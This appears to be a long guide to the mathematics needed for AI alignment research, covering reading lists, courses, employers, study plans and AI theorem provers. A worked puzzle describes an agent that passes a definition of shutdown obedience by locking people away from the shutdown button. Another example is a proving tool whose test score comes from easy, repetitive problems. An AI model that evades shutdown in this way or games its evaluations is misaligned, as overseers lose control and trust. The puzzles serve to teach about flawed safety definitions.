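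The choice of what to prove matters too. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, then claims that a structure called `safetyConstraint` gives provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes. In Lean, a structure lists what a user must supply, so defining one doesn't show that any AI system satisfies it. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that investment in Lean won't improve AI security by default, because somebody has to direct the provers at security problems. People stay in charge of the roadmaps for Tau Ceti, a library of formal mathematics that AI systems write.

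### What to learn

Readers of ARIA's theoretical work need to know about categories, functors and string diagrams, which show how components connect. Most arguments about Cartesian frames require only sets and functions. To judge a result proved in Lean, readers should be able to follow its definitions, list its hypotheses and find any axioms it uses, but they don't need to follow the proof.

Researchers who extend the categorical work need monads, which can represent different kinds of uncertainty, and higher categories, which have arrows between arrows. They also need knowledge specific to the system they study, such as control theory for a power grid. Researchers who work on certificates need martingales and Lyapunov functions. Those who work on heuristic arguments need probability and practice with small trained networks. People who formalize safety results need enough Lean to notice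 a definition that makes a theorem trivial. A good exercise is to repair the harm-budget statement and then prove it for a simple program that stops before it exceeds its budget.

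## Is mathematical maturity a requirement?

Mathematical maturity includes noticing when a definition makes a theorem trivial, as in the harm-budget example. It also includes being able to find the step where a proof fails, write a proof that others can check, work out what a new definition covers and leaves out, and learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook without a teacher.

Suppose we call a policy obedient if the agent shuts down in every history the policy can produce in which a person presses the shutdown button. An agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows one of two obedient policies. Is the agent's overall policy also obedient, and is this a good definition of obedience?

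The coin-tossing agent is obedient, because each history it produces could have come from one of the two policies. But a policy of locking everyone out of the room with the button is also obedient, since none of its histories contains a press. One fix is to also require that the agent not make a press less likely than if it had done nothing. The coin-tossing agent still qualifies, because its probability of a press is the average of the two policies' probabilities, which are both high enough.

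Now suppose the agent tosses a new coin every day to choose between two policies, and the door locks only if the agent turns one key on Monday and another on Tuesday. One policy turns only the first key and the other only the second, so neither ever locks the door. The agent turns both keys a quarter of the time, so it fails the repaired definition.

Solving this puzzle requires only averages and some care. Someone could recite Gödel's theorems and still fail it, or solve it without having heard of them. Course prerequisites also treat maturity as distinct from knowledge. Barak (2025), who taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, asks for mathematical maturity as well as proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory. Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, lists six subjects as background for its month-long course and describes maturity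 as "also very valuable".

People who treat mathematical maturity as decisive may mean that nobody can contribute without it, or that anyone who has it can learn the rest. Sceptics reply that it doesn't help people find the right question, or that it attracts them to neat problems that don't matter. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Can people contribute without it?

Organizers of training programmes select for mathematical ability. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad says it will choose applicants for its programmes in the second half of 2026 "on the basis of estimated mathematical strength". It usually finds that strength in people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, though it also considers research experience, general competence and motivation. Gergely and Kōshin's 2025 course on learning theory assumed the skill of a mathematics major but didn't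 require a degree. Applicants instead submitted solutions to two questions, one fairly straightforward and one hard, a more direct test of maturity than a degree.

The requirement may be lower than these descriptions suggest. Iliad's April 2026 cohort had 16 people from 40 applicants. Someone who wasn't a mathematics major asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would be enough. The organizers said this person would probably have got into the April cohort, but they couldn't predict later ones.

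Admission rules show what organizers believe, but they don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Selection also distorts comparisons among the people admitted. Suppose applicants have a 10% chance of producing useful research, plus 40 percentage points if they are strong at mathematics and another 40 if they have good judgement about problems. Half of the applicants have each quality, independently. Among all applicants, strong mathematicians succeed 70% of the time and the others 30%. If a programme admits everyone with at least one of the qualities, every weaker mathematician it admits has good judgement and succeeds 50% of the time. Strong mathematicians still succeed 70% of the time, so the apparent benefit of mathematical strength falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

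No published study seems to compare the later work of people who had the same training but different mathematical strength. Following up Iliad's April applicants wouldn't settle the question. If seven of the 16 participants and four of the other 24 applicants went on to do useful research, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Even a larger gap might be due to the course rather than mathematical strength.

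Whether mathematical maturity is required also depends on the kind of contribution. Proving a new bound on learning coefficients requires the ability to write proofs, but a first course in linear algebra is enough to run many interpretability experiments. Maturity is therefore close to a requirement for extending the theory, but nobody has shown that alignment research in general requires it.

### Does it carry over from other fields?

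Levine assumes that mathematical maturity can make up for a lack of experience in AI safety, and he ends each section of his survey with an open problem that he considers accessible to a working mathematician without that experience. Iliad makes a similar assumption in its course, which spends a single day on each topic, including singular learning theory.

Mathematicians are moving into AI safety. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum discussion from the summer of 2026, one participant mentions that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had left to work on safety at OpenAI. Another was giving up a postdoctoral position in mathematical physics for AI safety, and reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. These accounts show that mathematicians want to enter the field and that employers want some of them,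 but not how well the newcomers do. People who tried the move and gave up are also less likely to join such a discussion.

Feedback from courses has the same weakness. According to Iliad, participants in April generally liked the course and would recommend it, although the teaching was uneven and some doubted the choice of topics. But Iliad had already selected these participants for mathematical ability. The personal account *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course* says that a 2023 course on the mathematics of machine learning gave a good grounding in the main theoretical concepts, but is hesitant about recommending it to people just entering alignment.

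Skill with proofs probably transfers better than a sense of which assumptions are realistic. A mathematician from another field could find the example with the two keys, but might not know that language models usually choose each token at random. This random sampling makes an agent that randomizes at every step more realistic than one that tosses a single coin at the start. One participant in the forum discussion, who enjoys mathematics, considers it good training for alignment research because its habits of thought are useful elsewhere. The same participant advises against spending most of one's training time on it.

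### Is it enough?

The same discussion contains the most direct claim that mathematical maturity isn't a requirement. One participant recalls that, between about 2012 and 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work in agent foundations, often described alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one. They tried to divide it into small problems that mathematicians would enjoy. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, TsviBT, one of several researchers this participant asked for their views, adds that alignment is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

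TsviBT doubts that anyone can direct people to the parts that matter: "it just doesn't seem to work to point people at the problem." TsviBT's first explanation is that few people will live with an unresolved question for years and treat their basic assumptions as provisional while still making progress. TsviBT also considers overconfidence, insufficient intelligence and the possibility of being deluded.

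This is one researcher's impression, without a count of how many people tried or what they produced. TsviBT also sets a very high standard for success, and roughly estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem. If so, able mathematicians' failure to solve it is weak evidence of whether they did better or worse than anyone else. Another participant asked whether attractive little problems had ever drawn a mathematician into the field or led to useful work. Those who replied mentioned newer efforts, including Levine's, but no past success.

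Finding the right question can be a mathematical step. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, turned a vague question about confidence in unproved sentences into the logical induction criterion. They had to judge definitions, which is part of mathematical maturity, but they also had to care enough about the original question to reject precise versions that missed the point, which takes more than skill at proving given statements.

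### Can it mislead?

Another participant thinks many alignment problems are either ill-defined or too hard. The participant notes that most problems in computability theory are intractable, and that researchers make progress by working where there is enough structure. Alignment researchers who do the same have to find versions of their problems that are tractable but still relevant to AI. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agrees.

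The obedience puzzle shows how mathematical work can lose its relevance to alignment. The result about the coin tossed at the start extends to any number of policies, and someone could write a paper about such extensions without asking how to train an agent not to lock the door. The power-seeking theorems had a milder version of this problem because they left out how training shapes an agent's goals.

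However, researchers who aren't mathematicians also work on what they can measure. Interpretability researchers relied for years on scores on which partly random sparse autoencoders turned out to match fully trained ones. Some mathematical results that looked irrelevant to AI, such as theorems on recovering sparse signals, have also become useful. To test whether mathematical strength makes people choose worse problems, somebody would have to track which results other researchers later used, and compare mathematicians with everyone else. Without that comparison, the claim rests on examples, some of which support it while others count against it.

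Strong mathematicians can also end up working against the aims of alignment. The post that opened the forum discussion warns that leading mathematicians are joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for even five minutes. When asked for sources, its author cited almost only conversations with other mathematicians. The author would be satisfied if leading mathematicians stayed away from such jobs, and regards recruiting them to alignment as a stretch goal.

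### What changes when AI systems prove theorems

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten problems from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages but had not published the solutions. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six of them, and he expects AI systems to prove theorems better than people soon. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) still ranked AI models far below experienced academic mathematicians in August, but it appeared before OpenAI's much larger release in October.

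That release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from a test on about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing each. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to review them all. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean formalization could contain errors.

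Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others needed. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, and a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but few people had had time to read the rest.

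Some of those revisions changed statements and hypotheses as well as proofs. Lean can't check whether a statement is the right one or whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reports that, according to specialists, two of the most exciting results in it used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

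AI systems can do some of this judging too. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, the Anthropic model Claude Fable drafted about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for his public collection. GPT-5.6 Sol also found the gap in the bounded Löb proof during this check, so a model can find a flaw in an expert's hypothesis. It is not yet clear whether the model's judgements of relevance are good, because nobody has seen what most of the problems lead to.

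Participants in the forum discussion disagree about who gains from asking AI models for theorems. The opening post describes academics alarmed that amateurs can get a career-defining theorem by asking a model for one. Another participant replies that the big breakthroughs have so far come from strong professionals, who know which results are important enough to ask for. Neither post gives figures.

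Proving a statement that somebody else has made precise clearly takes less mathematical maturity than it used to, and learning unfamiliar material probably does too. In a reply under Iliad's original announcement, someone told another person, apparently a prospective applicant, that what they have is sufficient and that "Claude can fill in the rest". But this doesn't extend to judging whether a statement is the right one to prove. A model could quickly prove, and formalize in Lean, that the agent with one coin is obedient. The proof would be correct, but the definition would still classify an agent that locks everyone out as obedient.

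A good model might also detect the locked door. But in alignment, a person can't leave that judgement entirely to a model, because the theorem may be part of the case for trusting such models. Somebody still has to read the definition and ask which bad agents satisfy it. This takes less skill than proving a research theorem, so the requirement shifts towards judging statements and, for some people, becomes easier to meet.

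Understanding also matters more here than in a race to settle conjectures. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only ever a by-product. Avigad wants mathematicians to use AI but still teach students the core intuitions of their subject. So far, students have learned to judge definitions largely by trying to prove things from them, and nobody knows whether they can learn this as well when a model writes the proofs.

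## Reading lists, courses and how mathematicians retrain

Most guides to the mathematics of alignment reflect what their authors happened to study. John Wentworth admits in his 2021 *Study Guide* that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, which usually matches their own paths into the field. Newcomers therefore need to know what kind of work a guide prepares them for before judging its list of subjects.

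### What the guides ask for

Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* has changed little since 2015. It begins with set theory, computability and logic, and probability, then adds statistical inference, machine learning and general knowledge of AI. Readers who know these basics are then meant to pick one topic, such as decision theory or logical uncertainty, and study it in depth. The guide prepared people to join MIRI by attending a workshop or solving an open problem from MIRI's forum.

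MIRI has since added two notes that direct readers elsewhere. In the 2019 note it recommends newer introductions, and in the 2022 note it adds that it is hiring less. A researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 later said that nobody had really updated the reading list since then, and admitted having read almost none of the books on it. The researcher advised anyone planning to spend two years on the mathematics before applying for a job to discuss the plan with somebody at MIRI first.

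The 2019 note also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and later classes much less so. He also suggests learning enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that some x satisfies f(x) = x. The diagonal lemma behind Löb's theorem is one of these, and Nash used another to prove that equilibria exist.

RAISE, a project that made online courses in AI safety, turned the logical part of this material into 20 levels that run from truth tables to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The student constructs the real numbers at level 16, which is optional, and reaches the diagonal lemma at level 20. The course covers only logic, set theory and computability, with no probability, so somebody who finished it would still have been unprepared for most of the work in the field. RAISE planned to add other subjects but then ended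 all its projects. In its closing notice, it mentioned only "recent criticism" and left the explanation to a separate postmortem.

Vanessa Kosoy's list for her own programme is much shorter. It has textbooks on computational complexity (Goldreich), graduate probability (Durrett) and the theory of machine learning (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David), and a survey of bandit problems. She also names functional analysis, algorithmic information theory and Markov decision processes as important.

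The 2026 materials for Iliad's month-long course, the Intensive, consist of 19 modules with exercises and solutions. Levine arranges his 2026 survey by mathematical field so that mathematicians can start with the one they know, and he includes a glossary of machine learning terms.

| Subject | Soares | *Study Guide* | Kosoy | RAISE | Iliad materials | Levine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and computability | Basics | Core concepts | – | Most of the course | Part of a day | Main subject |
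| Set theory | Basics | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Probability | Basics | Bayesian | Graduate level | – | Prerequisite | Main subject |
| Analysis | – | Skip the core courses | Functional analysis | Real numbers, optional | Calculus | Main subject |
| Linear algebra | – | Several passes | – | – | Prerequisite | Main subject |
| Complexity theory | – | NP-completeness | Yes | – | A day on debate | – |
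| Game or decision theory | Later topic | Game theory | – | – | Parts of two days | Main subject |
| Machine learning | Basics | Built from scratch | Theory | – | Prerequisite, then taught | Glossary |

Every guide except RAISE's includes probability and at least some machine learning. The sharpest disagreement is over analysis. Wentworth considers a first analysis course mostly useless apart from the practice in writing proofs, and recommends learning the useful parts in courses on mechanics or finance. A commenter replied that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the foundations of modern mathematics. Wentworth answered that he would skip those prerequisites.

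Kosoy takes the opposite view of analysis in the list, and each view is right for its author's own work. The translation theorem for natural latents needs only the chain rules for entropy, while infra-Bayesian hypotheses about infinite histories need measures and convergence.

### Breadth first, or a problem first

Wentworth recommends breadth because a student's first exposure to a subject teaches them what questions it can be used to answer, and later courses add less. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on them. His list runs from data structures to synthetic biology, though he says nobody needs to study all of it.

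Some readers objected that the list is too long and that a good mentor would be more useful. Another recommended studying one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some changes of perspective don't come otherwise. One reader returned after four years, having studied roughly what the guide recommends. They enjoyed having the tools but still didn't know whether those tools would help improve the world.

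Levine advises mathematicians to choose a problem stated in familiar language, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and "start proving things". They learn other subjects when the problem requires them. This is faster if they can tell from the problem which subjects they need, but a student can't look up a tool without knowing it exists.

Suppose a student needs 30 hours to learn what a subject is for and another 200 to use it well. Mastering 12 subjects would take 2,760 hours. Surveying all 12 and mastering the two that a problem turns out to need would take 760. Going straight to the right two would take 460, so the survey adds 300 hours, but it saves time overall if it prevents at least two wrong choices. Both approaches take much less time than working through every prerequisite, and Soares likewise tells readers to skip what they know and not to "grind away for the sake of grinding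 away".

People also disagree about how soon to learn about real AI systems. An early version of Soares's guide had no AI textbook, because he wanted to list only what readers needed to understand MIRI's research at the time. A critic, who was trying to build an AI system himself, compared this to searching for a route from one end only. If every junction has ten exits and the route has six steps, searching forwards may mean checking a million routes, while searching from both ends to the middle means checking about 2,000.

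Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define its goal, so nobody could work backwards from it. His reply was more convincing when there were few capable systems to study. He later added an AI textbook, and the 2026 guides all assume or teach some deep learning.

### Taught courses

| Programme | Dates in 2026 | Place | Entry | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | 10–28 August; 5–30 October | Berkeley | Estimated mathematical strength | $5,000 for travel and housing |
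| Iliad Intensive | 7 September–2 October; 2–27 November | London | Estimated mathematical strength | $5,000 for travel and housing |
| Iliad Fellowship | 7 September–4 December | London | Estimated mathematical strength | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |
| Fields Institute course | 14 September–9 December | Toronto or online | No formal prerequisites, 60 places | Free at affiliated universities, otherwise C$500 |

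The deadlines for all of these had passed by early October. Iliad normally tells Intensive applicants its decision within two weeks of the deadline. It has written letters of invitation for people travelling from abroad, but it can't offer visas.

The Intensive is full-time. Students new to programming neural networks get a separate morning session, and on the reinforcement learning day, students choose between writing code and proving that the standard algorithms converge. The Fellowship is for research and gives each participant a mentor for three months.

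In April, participants criticized the uneven teaching and the choice of topics. A reader of the published materials found a more specific fault. The course claims that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it had a utility function, but critics of money-pump arguments reject this. Students who spend only a few hours on the claim, as part of a one-day module, may not notice that it is disputed.

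Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches the Fields Institute course, which has three hours of lectures a week. Ten weeks cover the course topics and two are for students' presentations. Students are graded on a project that should make a new contribution. Several weeks are more about AI systems than mathematics, and cover subjects such as how developers train language models and how attackers get around their safeguards. For a mathematician with a job or a degree to finish, the course may be a more realistic way to enter the field than a month abroad.

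Levine lists other programmes. ARENA teaches the engineering side, and MATS and SPAR match newcomers with mentors for a first research project.

### How mathematicians have moved

Stuart Armstrong, who moved from mathematics to alignment, recommends five texts to others who want to do the same. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the arguments about risk, and Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives most of the vocabulary needed for papers on machine learning. A short book on Gödel's theorems covers the logic. The other two are alignment papers, including his own work on agents that people can safely interrupt. One commenter thought the list suited conceptual research but said other kinds would require more machine learning. Another asked how to earn a living in the meantime.

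Andrew Critch wrote his advice for mathematics PhD students because more of them were asking for guidance than he and his colleagues could mentor. He tells them to read the basic arguments about AI risk, then three to ten technical papers that interest them. After that, they should either publish a paper at a leading machine learning conference or write up their own ideas for controlling a very capable system. Only then should they ask to visit a research group. Critch lists no mathematical subjects to study because he assumes the students can learn what they need. They lack knowledge of the problem and written evidence that they can work on it.

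Levine, who teaches mathematics at Cornell, used the AI model Claude Opus 4 to survey the field for his invitation. The model read about 100 papers on AI safety, summarized the results and techniques of each, and wrote drafts from those summaries. Levine then edited the drafts. Newcomers can use AI summaries in the same way to find papers that use mathematics they know. They still have to read the important papers themselves, because a summary can leave out an assumption that a theorem depends on.

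These accounts agree that mathematicians have to learn the alignment problem itself and the language of machine learning. Programming matters most to those who run experiments. To show what learning the problem involves, Levine gives the example of an AI tool that proves inequalities and whose proofs always pass a formal check. The tool can still fail its users if it proves a weaker inequality than they wanted, or if its high test score comes from short, repetitive problems. A mathematician who looks only at the proofs will miss both failures, because the first comes from the definition of success and the second from how the designers measured it.

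How long retraining takes is poorly documented. Armstrong and Critch give no timetable, and the postdoctoral researcher in mathematical physics who was leaving for AI safety in the summer of 2026 had only just begun. The only firm figures are course lengths, which reflect how much time organizers set aside rather than how long people take to become productive. Wentworth needed three textbooks and four courses to learn linear algebra and linear systems well, which suggests that even one subject can take a while.

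Two prominent mathematicians have moved into alignment research without a published plan of study. One of them, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, where he applied singular learning theory to alignment. The theory uses algebraic geometry, which he already knew, so he had part of the preparation he needed.

The other is the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* confirms that he is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI and considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), which introduces a podcast interview with him, adds that he is joining the safety team. The podcast TOE describes his departure from academia as temporary, so reports that he has left mathematics are overstated.

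He seems to have moved partly because of AI's effect on mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and that he worries mathematics is in jeopardy. He had also co-written a paper on AI models' disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. These interviews took place around the time of his move, so they explain why he went but can't show how well his skills transfer.

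### Resolution and other employers

Resolution is one of the largest new employers for theorists. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus founded it in 2026. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution* gives the month as May, while Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) gives it as June. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, leads its research, and Murfet is another founder. Resolution is based in Berkeley, and some staff work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

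Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution says it pays well above what academics and non-profit staff usually earn, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

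Resolution doesn't plan to hire junior researchers who need substantial mentorship, and it acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for junior ones. An established mathematician might qualify, but a new PhD would probably have to train elsewhere first.

Resolution may also lack the capacity to assess everyone who applies, since the postdoctoral researcher reported that its learning theory team had closed applications. That is one person's account, and the grant announcement invites theorists to apply. Specialists in agent foundations should also ask what work is available, because Resolution lists the subject as an area of interest under game theory, not as a team. The research directors it hires will determine which areas it covers.

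Mathematicians can also apply to the Alignment Research Center, which works on heuristic arguments, or stay at their university and seek a grant. Levine names Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute among the funders.

### Two sample study plans

Each of these plans takes 16 weeks at ten hours a week, or 160 hours, about a month of full-time study. Nobody has tested them, so the times are estimates.

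**A pure mathematician** with a doctorate and little programming experience mainly needs to learn the problem and some machine learning.

- Weeks 1–2: Read Levine's survey, starting with the most familiar field, and Iliad's introduction to alignment. Write a page about one theorem, explaining which failure it would help prevent and which of its assumptions a real system might violate.
- Weeks 3–7: Learn Python and PyTorch, a standard library for training networks. Reproduce the two-weight coin network, then train the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions and see when the pentagon appears.
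- Weeks 8–10: Read the original paper on superposition and as much frame theory as it takes to understand when directions can be spread evenly.
- Weeks 11–16: Work on a small open problem.

One of Levine's problems suits the last stage. He asks whether the toy model learns more separate features if training penalizes the average squared inner product between pairs of feature directions. The aim is to reduce the largest absolute inner product between any two unit-length feature directions.

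An example with four directions in a plane shows why the answer isn't obvious. If the directions are at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, four of the six pairs overlap by 0.71 and the other two by 0, so the average squared overlap is (4 × 0.5)/6 = 1/3. If two of the directions are at 0° and the other two are at 90°, two pairs overlap completely and four don't overlap at all, so the average is 2/6, which is also 1/3. This is the lowest possible average for four directions in a plane. The penalty is therefore the same for four separate features as for two merged pairs, although the largest overlap is 0.71 for the separate features and 1 for the merged pairs.

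The loss on the original task has to break the tie, and the mathematician next needs to find out whether it always does. A few training runs would suggest which answer to try to prove.

**A computer science graduate** who can already program and train a network needs more practice with proofs.

- Weeks 1–2: Do the same reading on alignment and write the same page.
- Weeks 3–8: Study proofs and probability. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*, which both Soares and Kosoy recommend, covers PAC learning and concentration inequalities. Reproduce the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem from memory, and then the bound for natural latents. Try each proof before asking an AI model for help, because the purpose is to learn where arguments fail.
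- Weeks 9–11: Read the proof that a debate's judge needs to see only about log n bits, which uses circuits and reductions that a computer scientist will recognize.
- Weeks 12–16: Work on a small problem that combines programming with proof.

For this last stage, Levine suggests a computation about FairBots with limited search budgets. The student chooses a weak proof system and two explicit programs, then tabulates the smallest budget at which they cooperate. A good first pair is FairBot and a program that always cooperates, because the proof only has to follow one line of code. Two FairBots are much harder, and a blind search for the proof may never finish. The student can instead write the proof by hand and have a program check it and count its symbols. If the proof fits within both budgets, the FairBots cooperate.

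Either project should end with a short write-up, even if the result is negative. Readers can submit solutions and corrections to Levine's online repository. Critch advises showing written work before asking for a visit, and the same advice applies to approaching mentors and employers.
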